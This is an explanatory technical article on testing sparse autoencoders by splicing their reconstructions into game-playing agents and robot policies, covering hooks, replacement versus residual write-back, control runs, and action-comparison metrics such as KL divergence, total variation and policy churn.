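# Testing sparse autoencoders by how an agent behaves when it runs on their reconstructions

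## Agents, sparse autoencoders and why next-token loss does not carry over

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that translates the internal activity of a larger network into a short list of features, then rebuilds the activity from that list. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, while many SAE features respond to something a person can name. The rebuilt activity never matches the original exactly, and the network may need what is missing. Researchers usually check this by replacing the original activity with the rebuilt version and measuring how much worse the network does its job.

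Most SAE research concerns language models, whose task in this test is to predict the next piece of text. A smaller number of studies apply SAEs to networks that play games or control robots. Because these networks choose actions, performing well means something different for them and has to be measured differently.

### A network that plays mazes

Here, an agent is a network that receives observations and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. A small, convenient example is a maze-solving network that Langosco and colleagues trained and that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later analysed in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. At every step, it receives a 64×64-pixel colour picture of the whole maze, including a mouse and a piece of cheese. Its five actions are up, right, down, left and do nothing. It has no memory, so its output depends only on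 the current picture.

A policy is the rule that gives an action, or a set of action probabilities, for each observation. Here the network computes five action probabilities, and whoever runs it can either sample an action from them or always take the most likely one. An episode (or rollout) is one run from the starting square to the cheese, or to a step limit. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and earns a reward of 10. The return is the total reward of an episode, so in this game it is either 10 or 0. The success rate is the average return over many mazes, divided by 10.

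The network also outputs a value estimate, a single number that predicts how much reward is still to come. The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses such estimates to measure whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. PPO also discounts reward, counting it for less the further away it is, so the estimate should rise as the mouse nears the cheese. Some other agents output only value estimates. A Q-network predicts the future return separately for each possible action, and the policy is to take the action with the highest prediction.

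The network turns a picture into an action through activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. About halfway through the maze network there are 32,768 of them, arranged as 128 grids of 16×16. Mini and colleagues found eleven grids that track where the cheese is. When they set one number in one of those grids to a large positive value, the mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Changing one activation in 32,768 can therefore redirect the agent, so a reconstruction with a small average error over all of them may still change what the agent does.

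### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition. An SAE is meant to undo it by learning a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and reconstructing each activation from only a few of them.

The version easiest to follow is the TopK autoencoder, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, define it. Write x for the activation vector. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b, multiplies by a matrix to get one score per feature, keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero:

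z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

The decoder adds up the directions of the surviving features, each weighted by its score, and restores the offset:

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small. TopK fixes the number of features that fire, whereas an older design lets any number fire and adds a penalty on their total strength. Training does not take into account what the network later does with x.

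Suppose an activation is x = (2.0, 0.9) and the dictionary contains the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). If b is zero and each score is the dot product of x with a direction, the scores are 2.0, 0.9 and 2.14. With k = 1, the encoder keeps only the largest score, 2.14, and the decoder returns 2.14 × (0.8, 0.6), which is about (1.71, 1.28).

To say how bad that is, one needs a scale. Normalised mean squared error divides the SAE's error by the error of a lazy alternative that always answers with the average activation x̄:

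NMSE = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

with both sums over the same set of activations. Explained variance turns this round:

R² = 1 − NMSE

A perfect SAE has an NMSE of 0 and an R² of 1, while one that always outputs the mean activation has an NMSE of 1 and an R² of 0. Papers prepare activations differently (Gao and colleagues, for instance, first rescale them all to the same length), so small differences in these scores between papers mean little.

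In the invented example, the squared error is 0.23. If the average activation is zero, always guessing the average gives an error of 4.81, so the NMSE is 0.048 and R² is about 0.95 on this one vector. An error this small can still change the agent's action. Suppose the rest of the network outputs "up" when the vector's second number is above 1 and "right" otherwise. The original 0.9 gives "right", but the rebuilt 1.28 gives "up". This can happen because squared error weights all directions in the activation space equally, while the later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others.

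Early research on SAEs for game-playing agents did little to test how the agents behave when they run on reconstructions. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained a TopK autoencoder with 2,048 features and k = 50 on the 512-unit last hidden layer of a small Q-network that plays the Atari game Ms. Pacman. About 80% of the features never fired in 1,000 test games. Some of the rest had a clear meaning, such as one that fires when the player moves left along the bottom of the screen. DuPlessie judged the autoencoder by looking at such features and did not report a score for games played on its reconstructions.

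### Loss recovered

Language-model researchers judge reconstruction errors by how they affect the model's predictions. They splice x̂ in place of x during the forward pass (the computation from input to output) and let the remaining layers run on x̂.

The text for this test is fixed in advance. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really comes next, averaged over positions. The tester measures the loss with the network intact, with the reconstruction spliced in, and with the activation set to zero. The score is

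loss recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_original)

The score is 1 if splicing does no harm and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than zeros. In an invented example, if the loss is 3.0 intact, 3.2 spliced and 8.0 with zeros, the score is 4.8 / 5.0, or 96%. If zeroing that layer raised the loss only to 4.0, the SAE would do the same damage, 0.2, but the score would drop to 0.8 / 1.0, or 80%.

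The measure goes back to Anthropic's dictionary-learning work. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Their main dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the layer's 512 neurons provide, and a dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. They advised taking the figures with "a significant grain of salt", partly because they expected a long tail of rare features, so that each further point of loss would take more features to recover than the last.

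Using zero as the floor is also a weakness, because zeroing the main channel between layers damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. When Gao and colleagues spliced a 16-million-feature autoencoder into GPT-4, it scored 98.2%, but the resulting loss was what one would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) still included the measure in *SAEBench*, which became the standard test suite for language-model SAEs, and warned that a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity is necessary but not sufficient. Chanin (2026) audited the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that none of the measures of feature quality distinguished between SAEs as clearly and consistently as squared error did. This is a good reason to keep reporting squared error when comparing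 training runs, but a weaker reason to trust it as a guide to behaviour, because it is computed at the activation and doesn't account for anything the later layers do.

### What changes when the network acts

Loss recovered requires a correct answer for each input, which in text is the next token. The maze network has no such labels, because PPO trained it from reward alone. These mazes have no loops, so each has exactly one shortest path to the cheese, and a tester could score the network's moves against it. But this network doesn't always go to the cheese. During training the cheese was in the top-right corner region, and when Mini and colleagues placed it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the corner anyway. Across some 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. An SAE that lost the corner-seeking tendency would score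 better against the shortest path but would be a worse copy of the network under study. The natural standard is therefore what the original network does with the same picture, whether or not its move is correct.

Next-token loss can be computed for some robot policies, but it would be a crude score. OpenVLA, for example, is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It writes each action as seven tokens, each naming one of 256 bins, so its predictions can be scored against recorded demonstrations. The loss treats a bin next to the recorded one as no better than a distant bin, even though the adjacent bin would move the arm almost correctly. A single output is also less informative than in text. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot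 policy produces a meaningful outcome only after many correct steps.

Averaging over tokens is defensible for a language model because its pretraining minimises that average. An agent like the maze player is trained to maximise return, and some steps affect return much more than others. Mini and colleagues call the place where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the corner a decision square. A wrong turn there can make the agent miss the cheese, while a wrong move halfway down a corridor may only add two steps, one to make it and one to undo it. In a hypothetical 50-step episode, a network that changes its action only at the decision square still agrees with the original on 98% of steps, but it may get no reward.

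An SAE can also cause errors that don't affect the score. One feature DuPlessie describes fires when Ms. Pacman loses her last life. The game then plays a short animation, during which the joystick has no effect. An SAE could change the chosen action on every one of those frames without changing the score, but an average over frames would count each change as an error.

The hardest difference to work around is that actions change later inputs. In the language-model test, if the spliced model predicts the wrong word at position 10, it still receives the true word before predicting position 11. A language model generating its own text loses this protection, but the standard test doesn't involve generation. The spliced policy, meaning the policy the network computes while a reconstruction is in place, gets no such correction. Suppose the maze player always takes its most likely action, and at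 one square the reconstruction changes that action from "up" to "do nothing". The mouse stays put. The next picture is identical and the network has no memory, so it does nothing at every step until the step limit, and the return falls from 10 to 0 because of a changed action at one square.

Simulated robots can also fail when an SAE reconstructs their policy's activations almost perfectly. Jin and colleagues spliced reconstructions into OpenVLA on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. At layer 16 the SAE explained 0.999 of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68.0% to 0.0%. In the typical failure, the arm's movements shrank to almost nothing and stayed there, because an arm that doesn't move gets no new image that could get it moving again. Another policy, π0.5, kept a success rate of at least 95% at every layer they tried under the same kind of test. But π0.5 can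 fail too. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, averaged its activations over the 50 tokens of an action sequence before encoding them, and its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% even though the NMSE was 0.05 or less. Small errors are a risk for robot policies even without an SAE; Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, note that small action errors compound over a long task under familiar conditions.

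### Four candidate measures

Action agreement is the share of states in which the spliced policy and the original choose the same action. Divergence between policies, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the action probabilities have moved, including shifts too small to change the most likely action. Value error is the gap between the network's value estimates with and without the reconstruction. Return is the total reward the spliced policy collects when it plays whole episodes itself.

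Agreement, divergence and value error can be measured using only saved observations, by running each one through the network twice, with and without the reconstruction, and comparing the outputs. In this recorded-state test, the outputs don't affect which states come next. Measuring return requires a closed-loop test, in which the spliced policy acts and so determines the states it encounters. Closed-loop tests take far more resources, especially on robots, which is the main reason people use recorded-state tests.

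The measures can also be used together. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) tests SAEs on policies for bargaining and for the card game Goofspiel, and reports agreement, a KL divergence and return from rollouts. It also splits the data by complete episodes, rather than single steps, into separate sets for training the SAE, developing the method and evaluating it. This is a sensible precaution for an agent, because two neighbouring pictures from one maze run differ by a single step of the mouse. If one were used for training and the other for evaluation, the SAE would be tested on nearly the same input it was trained on.

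## Putting the reconstruction into the network

To splice a reconstruction into an agent, a tester needs a hook, which is code that runs whenever the forward pass reaches a chosen point and can read or overwrite the activations there. The code is short, but a tester can easily put the hook in the wrong place or write back values that don't test the SAE.

### From episodes to a spliced policy

The tester first chooses a layer. Ideally, everything the policy needs from the observation passes through it, because otherwise the later layers can get the missing information by another route. Depth also matters, because an error at an early layer passes through more layers in which it can grow. Jin and colleagues trained SAEs at four depths of OpenVLA and kept the last layer for their later experiments, because it was the only one where the spliced policy still completed a fair share of tasks. Anyone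 who picks a layer this way should measure its success rate again on new starting states, since the best of several noisy scores is probably a little too high.

The next step is to run the original agent and save the activations at that layer, labelled by episode and step. Jin and colleagues recorded 50 episodes of each task. For one of their comparisons, Grant and colleagues trained only on successful episodes, which leaves out the awkward states that a spliced policy may reach after a mistake. Counting empty inputs can also raise the explained variance. The vision-language part of π0.5 has slots for a camera that these robots lack and for unused text. When Jin and colleagues counted every slot, the average explained variance was at least 0.963 at each layer they tried. When they counted only slots with real content, the lowest average was 0.852.

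The tester then sets aside whole episodes for evaluation, because neighbouring steps are very similar. Grant and colleagues measured the similarity of two steps by dividing the number of features active at both by the number active at either. They found values of 0.61 to 0.71 for consecutive steps and 0.12 to 0.18 for random pairs.

After training, the hook has to undo any rescaling that the training code applied. The SAEs in *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a comparison of robot policies, work on activations from which the code has subtracted a learned offset b and the vector's own average μ, before dividing by the remaining length r. The decoder's output ŷ approximates this rescaled vector, so a splice would have to write

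x̂ = r ŷ + μ + b

Without this step, the later layers would receive a vector of roughly length 1, and a good SAE would look broken. But μ and r come from the original activation, so two numbers per vector still reach the later layers without passing through the dictionary.

The hook overwrites the activation on every forward pass of the episode. A policy that plans several movements per call runs fewer times than the robot moves. In Jin and colleagues' trials on a physical robot, π0.5 planned 50 movements at a time and an episode lasted at most 300 movements, so the policy ran at most six times.

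*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains a new linear layer, together with the SAE, to predict a game-playing agent's action scores directly from the SAE's features. This can look like a splice, but it tests whether the features contain enough information to choose the action. Accurate predictions don't show that the agent's own later layers, which had no such training, can choose the action from the reconstruction.

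### Checking the hook

Before using the SAE, the tester should run the agent with a hook that writes back exactly what it read. The actions should match the original ones in every digit. If they don't, the hook is changing the policy, perhaps by rounding the numbers or putting the dimensions of an image in the wrong order, and the tester would mistake that change for an effect of the SAE. Some GPU operations give slightly different results each time, so it's also worth running the original network twice to check whether the two runs match.

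A check that a do-nothing hook leaves the agent's actions unchanged should compare the action values themselves. Grant and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 1.0 between actions with and without such a hook, but cosine similarity compares only the direction of two vectors, so a hook that halved every movement would also score 1.0.

A do-nothing hook also passes this check when it isn't connected to anything. This could easily happen in SmolVLA, a small robot policy, because its code calls the parts of each layer directly and skips the function that normally runs the whole layer, so a hook on that function never fires. In π0.5, a hook on the final output of the last vision-language layer can fire and still have no effect. The network discards that output, and the vision-language part passes information to the action-producing part through cached intermediate results. Jin and colleagues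 left that layer out for this reason. Grant and colleagues saw the same symptom in ACT, a policy for two-armed robots. When they overwrote its activations with ones from another task, every bit of the output stayed the same.

Any SAE spliced in at such a point would get a perfect score on every measure. As a second check, the tester therefore needs to write something destructive there, such as zeros, and confirm that the actions change.

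For SmolVLA, Grant and colleagues inserted the reconstruction at the output of each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP). This works, but it makes the test easier. These networks are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. Replacing the MLP output changes only one contribution to that total and leaves everything from earlier layers intact. When Jin and colleagues tried both places at OpenVLA's last layer on one set of tasks, the success rate was 83% when they replaced the MLP output and 67% when they replaced the whole residual stream.

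### Replacement and residual write-back

Write h for the original activation, z for its features and D(z) for the decoder's output. The reconstruction error is e = h − D(z). Replacement writes the decoder's output over the activation:

h → D(z) = h − e

The later layers now receive only what the dictionary can express, and any change in behaviour comes from the missing e.

Researchers often want to know something else, namely what happens when they switch off or strengthen a particular feature. The reconstruction error would get in the way, so they change the features from z to z′ and add only the resulting difference to the original activation. This is residual write-back:

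h → h + D(z′) − D(z)

Since h = D(z) + e, the right-hand side equals D(z′) + e, which is the edited reconstruction plus everything the dictionary missed. If the edit multiplies a set S of features by α and the decoder is linear, the decoder's offset cancels and the change is

(α − 1) Σ z_i d_i

summed over the features in S, where d_i is the direction of feature i.

If nobody edits a feature, z′ equals z, the two decoder terms cancel, and the hook writes h. This is true for any encoder and decoder, including random ones, so unedited residual write-back gets a perfect score however bad the SAE is. In the earlier example with h = (2.0, 0.9), replacement writes about (1.71, 1.28) and changes the action from "right" to "up", while unedited residual write-back writes (2.0, 0.9) and the action stays "right".

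It does make a good software check, because it runs the encoder and decoder and should still reproduce the original actions. Only replacement is suitable for judging a dictionary. Papers need to state which method they used, since Grant and colleagues found that switching could turn near-total failure into a high success rate on some robot policies.

Residual write-back has a weakness in editing experiments too. Suppose a feature tracks the cheese in the maze, but part of the information about the cheese's position is in e. Switching the feature off leaves that part in place, so the mouse may still find the cheese. The tester could wrongly conclude that the feature doesn't matter.

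### Choices that depend on the agent's design

The usual way to apply an SAE to a convolutional layer, such as the maze network's 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, is to treat each of the 256 grid positions as a separate vector of 128 numbers and encode them all with the same SAE. With four times as many features as inputs, the encoder has about 65,000 weights, whereas encoding all 32,768 numbers as a single vector would take more than four billion. Encoding each position separately means the error score averages over 256 positions, most of which show walls or empty corridor. An SAE could reconstruct those well and fail to reconstruct the cheese, so it helps to report the error near the mouse and the cheese separately.

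Robot policies often use several tokens for one decision. OpenVLA produces its seven action tokens in sequence, feeding each one back in to produce the next. In a recorded-state test, the tester must feed in either the original network's earlier tokens, which isolates the error at each token, or the spliced policy's own, as happens when the robot acts. π0.5 refines 50 planned movements together over ten passes, so a hook in its action-producing part handles 500 vectors per decision. Jin and colleagues label each vector by decision, pass and position in the plan. Averaging over the 50 positions before encoding, as in the π0.5 failure described earlier, discards the differences between them.

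In the maze network, the action probabilities and the value estimate come from the same earlier layers, often called a shared trunk. A splice in the trunk affects both outputs, so one forward pass gives the data for action agreement and value error. A splice after the two branches separate can affect only one of them. Some agents use a separate network for values, so there is no value error to report for a splice in the policy network.

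Recurrent agents carry a memory from one step to the next. If the reconstruction is spliced in before the memory update, its error enters the memory and affects later steps, even when the observations come from a recording. A tester can restore the original memory before each step to measure the errors one at a time, or let the altered memory carry over to include how they accumulate. Both methods are reasonable, but they can give very different results. In a closed-loop test, the altered memory has to carry over because the spliced policy has no other memory.

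Splicing several layers at once is a harder test than splicing one, because later SAEs receive activations that earlier ones have distorted, and they were not trained on such inputs. Testing each layer alone first shows which SAEs fail on their own. The combined test is needed to support the claim that the dictionaries together describe the whole computation, because a network with one spliced layer still uses its own activations at every other layer.

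### Matching the sampling noise

Many robot policies start from random noise and refine it into a movement plan. In flow matching, one way of doing this, the network predicts at each pass how the plan should change. Leaving out some detail, the update that *vla.cpp* (2026), a program for running such policies, implements is

A_(k+1) = A_k + (τ_(k+1) − τ_k) v(A_k, τ_k, o)

Here A_0 is the starting noise, v is the predicted change, o is the information from the observation, and τ marks progress through the refinement. Different starting noise can give a different plan for the same observation, so if the original and spliced networks start from different noise, the comparison mixes the effect of the SAE with the effect of the noise.

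Grant and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by overwriting activations near the end of π0.5's action-producing part with ones recorded in another run. The predicted changes then no longer depended on the current plan, so they added up to the same total V in both runs. The recorded run ended at ε_old + V and the new one at ε_new + V, where ε is the starting noise, so the plans differed by exactly ε_new − ε_old. When the new run started from the old noise, it reproduced the recorded action exactly. With two fresh draws of noise, the errors were 2.18 and 3.73, compared with a length of 1.03 for the action itself. An SAE splice should produce smaller errors, because the network can still respond to the current plan and correct some of the difference, but there is no reason to expect it to correct all of it.

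The fix is to give both networks the same starting noise. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) does this when comparing how robot policies respond to different instructions from the same recorded states. The plans should be free to diverge after the first pass, because that divergence is the effect under study.

Saving the noise is safer than setting the same random seed, because one of the control runs below also draws random numbers, which would change all later draws from the same generator. Saved noise may not transfer between policies, because most policies in *vla.cpp* start from one kind of noise, while Evo-1 starts from uniformly distributed noise. In a closed-loop test, the tester can give the nth decision the same noise in both runs, even after the robots have reached different states. For an agent that samples from action probabilities, the tester can similarly reuse the random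 number that selects the action.

### Comparison runs

A success rate under splicing means little without other runs to compare it with. All the runs can use the same hook and differ only in what the hook writes into the network.

| Run | What the hook writes in place of h |
| --- | --- |
| Original network | h |
| SAE reconstruction | D(z) |
| Zeroed layer | 0 |
| Mean activation | the average of h over the training episodes |
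| Random error of the same size | h + ‖h − D(z)‖ u, where u is a random direction of length 1 |
| Random dictionary | the output of an SAE whose decoder directions stay random |

The original network has to start from the same states as the spliced one. In two evaluations by Jin and colleagues on the same ten tasks, the unmodified OpenVLA succeeded 65% of the time in one and 76% in the other. A tester who took the baseline from one evaluation and the spliced score from the other could misjudge the SAE's effect by 11 points.

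Zeroing a layer shows how much the policy needs it. When Grant and colleagues zeroed single layers in SmolVLA's action-producing part, the success rate averaged about 57% across four sets of tasks, compared with 67% for the intact policy. Splicing in SAE reconstructions there also gave 67%, but an SAE that output only zeros would have lost just ten points. In X-VLA, another robot policy, zeroing any single layer brought success to 0%, so a high success rate with spliced reconstructions would be stronger evidence that they preserve what the policy needs.

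Zeros can also hurt performance because they are unlike anything the later layers normally receive. The mean activation avoids some of this because its values are typical, yet it carries no information about the current observation. If everything passes through the hooked layer, the maze player then has the same action probabilities at every step. It may still reach the cheese by chance in some mazes, so only success beyond that counts in an SAE's favor.

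Adding a random error of the same size tests whether the SAE's error does more harm than its size alone would explain. The result depends heavily on how the random direction is chosen. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) measured how far different errors of equal size shifted a small language model's predictions. SAE errors had a much larger effect than errors in completely random directions. But real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and the model seems more sensitive to the directions in which they vary most. Errors in the direction of the difference between two real activations usually had an effect close to that of SAE errors, though this varied by layer. For an agent, the tester can take two activations from other episodes, subtract one from the other, and rescale the difference to the size of the SAE's error at that step.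 Neither should be the current activation, because subtracting that partly erases it and has a larger effect.

In a closed-loop test, a control that adds a fresh random error at each step could also beat the SAE even if the control's errors were no less harmful on any single step. An SAE makes the same error every time it receives the same activation, and *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error vector from the activation in language models. If the maze player gets stuck doing nothing, a new random error may change its action and free it, whereas the SAE would repeat the same error and keep it there. Running the control a second time with one fixed error direction per episode would reveal this effect.

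The random dictionary tests whether the learned features matter. An untrained SAE is too easy to beat because its reconstructions are poor. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) proposes tougher baselines. One fixes the decoder's directions at random values and trains everything else. Another lets the directions move but keeps their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher. On language models, these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs, with an explained variance of 0.79 compared with 0.85 for the trained SAEs, and a score of 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing features. A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves considerable room for learning, so the fixed decoder is the cleaner control. If an agent acts as well on the fixed-decoder SAE's reconstructions as on the trained SAE's, preserved behaviour is no evidence that the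 trained SAE found the directions the network uses.

This control is especially useful when there are few episodes to train on. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited computing and a fixed store of activations, reconstruction can appear to level off while SAEs trained from different random seeds have directions hardly more alike than random ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that SAEs get similar reconstruction scores on trained language models and on models with random weights. A tester can repeat that comparison with an agent's untrained network, but only for reconstruction scores, because an untrained agent has no useful behaviour for a splice to preserve.

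## Comparing actions on recorded states

For an agent with a fixed list of actions, a recorded-state test gives two sets of action probabilities for each saved observation: π from the original network and π̂ from the spliced policy. Several metrics can compare the two, and the same SAE can score nearly perfectly on one and poorly on another.

### Agents that choose from a list of actions

A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest probability or, in a Q-network, the highest predicted return. For such a policy, action agreement is the share of recorded states in which the top action stays the same after splicing.

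Agreement is harder to define for agents that sample their actions. It's simpler to compare the two networks' action probabilities directly than to draw an action from each and count the matches. Independent draws can give a low score even when the SAE is perfect. If a policy picks among three actions with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, two independent draws from it match only 42% of the time. Using the same random number for both draws fixes this, but when the two networks' probabilities differ, the number of matches still depends on the order in which the code lists the actions.

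Total variation distance does this:

TV(π, π̂) = ½ Σ |π(a) − π̂(a)|

The sum runs over the actions, and TV is the amount of probability that splicing moves from some actions to others. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no action in common. However the two policies' draws are paired, they match with probability at most 1 − TV, so this is the natural version of action agreement for a sampling agent. A greedy policy puts all its probability on one action, so TV is 1 in states where splicing changes the top action and 0 elsewhere. Averaging 1 − TV over states then gives ordinary action agreement.

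The Kullback–Leibler divergence looks at ratios of probabilities instead of differences:

KL(π ‖ π̂) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π̂(a))

KL(π ‖ π̂) is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. It weights each action by how often the original network takes it, so it is large when the spliced policy rarely takes an action that the original takes often, and infinite when the spliced policy never takes that action. The reverse direction, KL(π̂ ‖ π), is large when the spliced policy often takes an action that the original almost never takes.

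Suppose the original policy jumps 0.1% of the time and otherwise walks, while the spliced policy jumps 10% of the time. KL(π ‖ π̂) is about 0.10 nats and KL(π̂ ‖ π) is about 0.37. If the original instead jumps 10% of the time and the spliced policy 0.1%, the two values swap. KL(π ‖ π̂) is a sensible default, because the usual worry is that the SAE has lost something the agent does. KL(π̂ ‖ π) matters more if a jump can end in a pit. Both come from the same saved probabilities, so a tester may as well report both, and should label each. In games that forbid some moves, the code should first remove those moves from both policies, because a single illegal move can otherwise make the divergence infinite.

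Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures. With KL in nats, and in either direction,

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

This also holds for averages over states, so if a paper reports only an average KL of 0.02 nats, readers can conclude that splicing moves at most 10% of the probability on average. A small TV does not limit KL in the same way. If the spliced policy never takes an action that the original takes 1% of the time, KL(π ‖ π̂) is infinite, even though TV can be as small as 0.01.

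### A flipped action and a flattened policy

Two invented examples, each with four actions, show how much the measures can differ. Logits are a network's raw scores for the actions, and each action's probability is proportional to e^logit. Splicing changes the logits from (2.00, 1.95, 0, −1) to (1.95, 2.00, 0, −1) in the first example and from (3, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0) in the second.

| | First example | Second example |
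| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy action | changes | stays the same |
| Chance of the first action when sampling | 47% → 45% | 87% → 48% |
| TV | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| KL(π ‖ π̂) | 0.001 nats | 0.34 nats |
| KL(π̂ ‖ π) | 0.001 nats | 0.44 nats |

In the first example, the KL divergence is close to zero and a sampling agent behaves almost exactly as before, but a greedy agent always takes a different action in this state than it did before. In the second, a greedy agent takes the same action as before, but a sampling agent now takes one of the other three actions 52% of the time instead of 13%.

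The right measure therefore depends on how the agent picks its actions when it runs. Agreement on the top action suits a greedy agent, and total variation suits one that samples. KL is worth adding for a sampling agent when rare actions matter, because total variation barely changes when an action's probability goes from 0.1% to 1%. The maze network can run either way, so agreement is the wrong measure if the agent will sample its moves.

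KL is still useful with greedy agents as a warning that the choice of action may be close to changing. In the second example, the first action's lead fell from 3 to 1, so a smaller further error would be enough to change the choice. The action gap is the best action's lead over the second-best, measured in Q-values. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses the fact that if no score changes by more than Λ, the greedy action can change only where the gap is at most 2Λ, because the best score can fall by Λ while the second-best rises by Λ. The same reasoning applies to logits. A tester can count the recorded states with gaps of at most 2Λ to get an upper limit on the number of flips, though the real number may be much lower. In the second example, Λ is 2 and the gap is 3, so a flip was possible but didn't happen.

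Action gaps also differ between agents. In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) widened the gaps of deep Q-networks that play Atari games by adding a layer with no trainable parameters to the output. If two SAEs disturb the Q-values of two agents equally, the agent with the wider gaps will usually have the higher agreement. Agreement scores are therefore a poor way to compare SAEs from different agents.

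KL is awkward for Q-networks because they don't output probabilities. A tester can produce probabilities by dividing the Q-values by a temperature and applying a softmax, but the KL then depends largely on the temperature chosen. If the logits in the first example were Q-values, the KL would be 0.001 nats at a temperature of 1 and about 4.9 nats at a temperature of 0.01. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) proves that the KL for such policies is at most 2κ if no Q-value changes by more than κ times the temperature. This limit is loose. In the first example, at a temperature of 1, it allows 0.1 nats when the actual KL is 0.001. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, agreement and the gaps are more informative than a KL with an arbitrary temperature.

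### Policy churn as a yardstick

A single step of ordinary training can change a Q-network's choice in about one state out of ten, so 90% agreement between the spliced policy and the original is not necessarily a serious failure.

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues compared Q-networks with copies of themselves from one update earlier, using states from the agents' stored experience. Across 15 Atari games, one update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a common kind of Q-network, and in about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. When the team asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000. In Pong, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states late in training, when the agent's score had stopped improving.

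Small action gaps explain some of the churn, since a training method that widens the gaps reduced it substantially. Training only a linear function on top of fixed features also reduced churn sharply, which suggests that churn comes from updates to a deep network changing its outputs in states that weren't in the training batch. Redundant actions don't seem to explain churn, since giving every game the full set of 18 joystick actions, many of which do the same thing, barely changed the rate.

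In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), Tang and Berseth found that churn also occurs beyond Q-networks. They observed it in PPO, the method that trained the maze network, and in TD3 and SAC, two methods for continuous control. When they penalised changes to the network's outputs on states outside the training batch, agents learned faster or reached higher returns in most tasks. Schaul and colleagues, however, found that reducing churn sometimes hurt performance, because the constant changes helped the agent explore. Hussing and colleagues compared policies from separate training runs on 18 continuous-control tasks. Their method reduced the divergence between these policies about a hundredfold without lowering performance. These results suggest that two policies can differ in many states and still earn similar returns.

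Churn is an easy baseline to measure for an SAE test. If the training code saved two neighbouring checkpoints, the tester can measure how often they choose the same action on the recorded states and compare that with how often the spliced policy agrees with the original. An SAE that changes fewer actions than one late training update does is at least not disturbing the policy unusually often.

The action changes an SAE causes may be more harmful than churn, the action changes caused by training updates. Schaul and colleagues suspect that churn mostly swaps actions to which the network assigns nearly equal values, whereas an SAE that fails to reconstruct the cheese could replace a good action with a bad one. The next update may also reverse a change caused by churn, while the SAE's error stays the same.

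### Continuous actions

Many agents output numbers, such as how far to move an arm, instead of choosing an action from a list. Two such outputs almost never match exactly, so the tester needs to measure how far apart they are.

Some of these policies output a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution for each number, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. KL then has an exact formula, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives for comparing a policy before and after an update. For an original policy with μ and σ and a spliced one with μ̂ and σ̂, it is

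KL(π ‖ π̂) = ln(σ̂/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̂)²) / (2σ̂²) − ½

for one number. If the policy draws the numbers independently, the total is the sum over all of them. When splicing leaves σ unchanged, the formula shrinks to (μ − μ̂)² / (2σ²), which is half the squared error measured in standard deviations. A shift of 0.1 in the mean costs 0.02 nats if σ is 0.5, but 50 nats if σ is 0.01.

Measuring the shift relative to σ makes sense for an agent that samples its actions, because a shift much smaller than the agent's own noise will hardly show in what it does. But people often evaluate an agent using only the mean. σ then has no effect on the agent's actions, and KL would only add an irrelevant scale. Tang and Berseth likewise use KL for policies that sample and mean squared error for those that don't.

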